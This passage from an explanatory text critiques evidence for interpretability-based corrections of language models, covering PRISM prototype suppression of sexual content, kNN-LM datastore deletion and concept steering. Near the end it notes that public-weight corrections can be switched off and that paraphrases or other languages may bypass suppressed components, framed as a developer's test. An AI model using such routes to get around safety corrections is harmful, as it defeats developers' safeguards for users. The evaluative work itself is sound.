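More than half of the total gain came from ARC Easy. The average gain on the other three tests was 1.5 points. The average of 43.30 also leaves out the tests with only two answer options, on which neither controller gave consistent gains, so it covers only the kind of test where the method worked. Ley and colleagues suggest that two-option tests are more sensitive to the model's general preference for one option, which is plausible.

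The autoencoder is a sensible control because it had the same number of features and the same limit on how many could be active. But it trained on only 10 million tokens, while PRISM learned its prototypes over 10 billion. The comparison supports the claim that prototypes contain useful information for these tasks, but a better-trained autoencoder might have narrowed the gap.

The controllers leave the language model's weights unchanged but require labelled questions. Ley and colleagues chose each controller's settings on part of the training questions and measured accuracy on separate ones, so the gains aren't just memorised answers. An auditor can conclude that reweighting the named prototypes corrected these answers. To find out what else changed, the auditor would have to count the questions that went from right to wrong, because the net gain in accuracy doesn't show them.

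### Checking suppression for side effects

In PRISM's largest correction experiment, Ley and colleagues tried to remove sexual content. They compared each prototype's most favoured words with a list of sexual keywords and flagged 86 of the 16,384 prototypes. They acknowledge that the list produced false positives. One flagged prototype is labelled "Explorations of gender and sexuality", and its matching words include "woman", "girl", "female" and "male" as well as explicitly sexual ones.

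At each step of writing, the program multiplied each flagged prototype's usual effect on the logits by −5 and added the result. This does more than remove the prototype's effect. If an active prototype normally adds 0.6 to a word's logit, the correction subtracts 3.0, so the prototype now lowers the logit by 2.4. The program also corrected for flagged prototypes that were similar to the context but that the model hadn't selected, so it subtracted some effects that weren't in the logits. The experiment therefore tests whether these directions are useful for steering, but it doesn't show what the model would have written without the prototypes.

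Ley and colleagues used prompts designed to elicit sexual content to generate 50,000 pairs of texts, one with suppression and one without. A language model, Mistral-Small-24B, scored each text separately. For sexual content, 0 meant little or none, 1 meant restrained discussion, such as clinical or policy writing, and 2 meant a concrete sexual scene. With suppression, the average fell from 0.668 to 0.154. Text quality, also scored from 0 to 2, was almost the same, at 1.010 and 1.003.

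| Score without suppression | Number of pairs | Number scoring 0 with suppression | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17,170 | 15,110 | 88% |
| 1 | 32,275 | 26,754 | 83% |
| 2 | 555 | 475 | 86% |

Only 555 of the original texts, or about 1%, contained explicit scenes. The average fell mainly because suppression removed restrained discussion of sexuality, which might include sexual health advice. This is a success if the developer wanted to block all mention of the subject, but a serious side effect if they wanted to block only explicit writing.

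The 2,060 texts that went from 0 to a higher score aren't good evidence of a side effect. The share scoring 0 after suppression was similar in all three groups, so a text's original score barely predicts its score after suppression. Changing the logits can make the model write a different text, and some of these texts will be sexual by chance. The auditor should compare the overall rates instead. The share of texts scoring above 0 fell from about 66% to about 15%.

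The quality scores have limits too. A score of 1 meant understandable text with problems such as awkward phrasing or repetition, so the model wrote fairly poorly in both conditions. The judge also didn't check whether the text stayed relevant. In the published examples, one corrected text turned to camera settings and another to Japanese characters, and both scored 1 for quality.

Ley and colleagues tried suppression multipliers from −1 to −20, and quality stayed level up to −5 but fell sharply at −20. All the prompts were about sexual content, so the results can't show how suppression affects ordinary writing. The false positives suggest testing it on text such as biographies of women, medical advice and articles about gender. Suppressing 86 randomly chosen prototypes at the same strength would also show how much of the effect depends on choosing the right ones.

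### Deleting entries from a datastore

In models such as kNN-LM, a developer can delete a passage instead of suppressing a component. Deletion changes the prediction because the model uses the stored passages to compute the next word's probabilities. In PRISM and Steerling, the stored passages or vectors serve only to explain the output. Deleting a dangerous guide from Steerling's search index would therefore hide it from the auditor without changing the model's answer.

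In the earlier kNN-LM example, two neighbours at distance 1 predicted "Paris" and one at distance 2 predicted "Lyon", which gave "Paris" a probability of 0.511. When the developer deletes one Paris entry, the model retrieves the next closest entry in its place. If that entry also predicts "Paris", at a distance of 1.5, the probability falls only to 0.503. Removing a fact from the datastore therefore requires finding every passage that states it, including paraphrases.

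Even if the only neighbours left were other cities, "Paris" would keep the 0.30 from the base model. The base model's contribution matters more with private data. Suppose the base model has memorised a telephone number and gives the next digit a probability of 0.9. With the same mixing weight, the digit would still have a probability of at least 0.675 after every copy of the number was deleted from the datastore.

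Deletion removes a text's influence more completely when the base model never trained on that text, as with SILO's riskier documents, although other passages may contain the same information. Deleting an entry also has fewer side effects than suppressing a prototype, because it changes predictions only in contexts where the entry would have been a neighbour, while suppressing a prototype can affect every context that resembles it. FlexOlmo similarly allows users to remove a whole collection by leaving out the module trained separately on it.

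### Why the data's effect can remain

Prototype suppression in PRISM changes the logits after the backbone has finished, so the hidden state for any given context is the same with and without suppression. Whatever the model learned from the suppressed data about representing that context is still there. The calculation therefore doesn't support Ley and colleagues' description of suppression as effectively removing the impact of chosen subsets of the data.

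Anyone who can turn off the correction can restore the original behaviour without further training. This is a practical risk for Steerling because its weights are public.

Even with the correction on, the information can also reach the output through other components. Other prototypes, unlabelled concepts or the residual may support the same words, and a reworded request may activate components that the auditor never flagged. A developer can test for this with paraphrases, other languages and indirect questions. If the behaviour returns, the correction missed some of these components. If it doesn't, the developer has better evidence that the correction works in use, but still no evidence that the model has forgotten the information.

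A change in a model's wording can easily be mistaken for a deeper correction. In *Introducing Clarity*, a demonstration of Guide Labs' chat platform, Plant and Guo (2026) asked the model to describe a computer scientist and got a description centred on men. They suppressed a concept called "Person-Role Nouns", and the new description was gender-neutral. They concluded that people could be more confident in the chatbot's ability to support hiring. But the concept's name refers to a type of noun, not to gender, and the model could avoid gendered words while still ranking a man's application above a woman's. To support their conclusion, they would need to compare the model's decisions on applications that differed only in gender.

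### Why a successful correction doesn't identify the source

Suppose the auditor suppresses a "smoke devices" concept and the model stops writing the guide, with no side effects on related questions. This is good evidence that the concept helped to produce the answer, but it doesn't show that the retrieved guide caused the fault, because the test changed only the concept. The suppression would have worked equally well if the search had returned a different guide or an unrelated page, such as one about Abraham Lincoln.

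The passages and the answer can share a component for many reasons. The model may have learned the component from thousands of other texts and represented the retrieved guide the same way because the guide covers the same subject. A passage from outside the training data could also activate the component strongly, even though the model can't have learned anything from it.

To test whether the guide caused the output, the developer would have to retrain the model without the guide and its near-copies. If the base model answers dangerous requests because its training data contained few refusals, removing the guide would probably make little difference, and adding examples of refusals would be a better correction.
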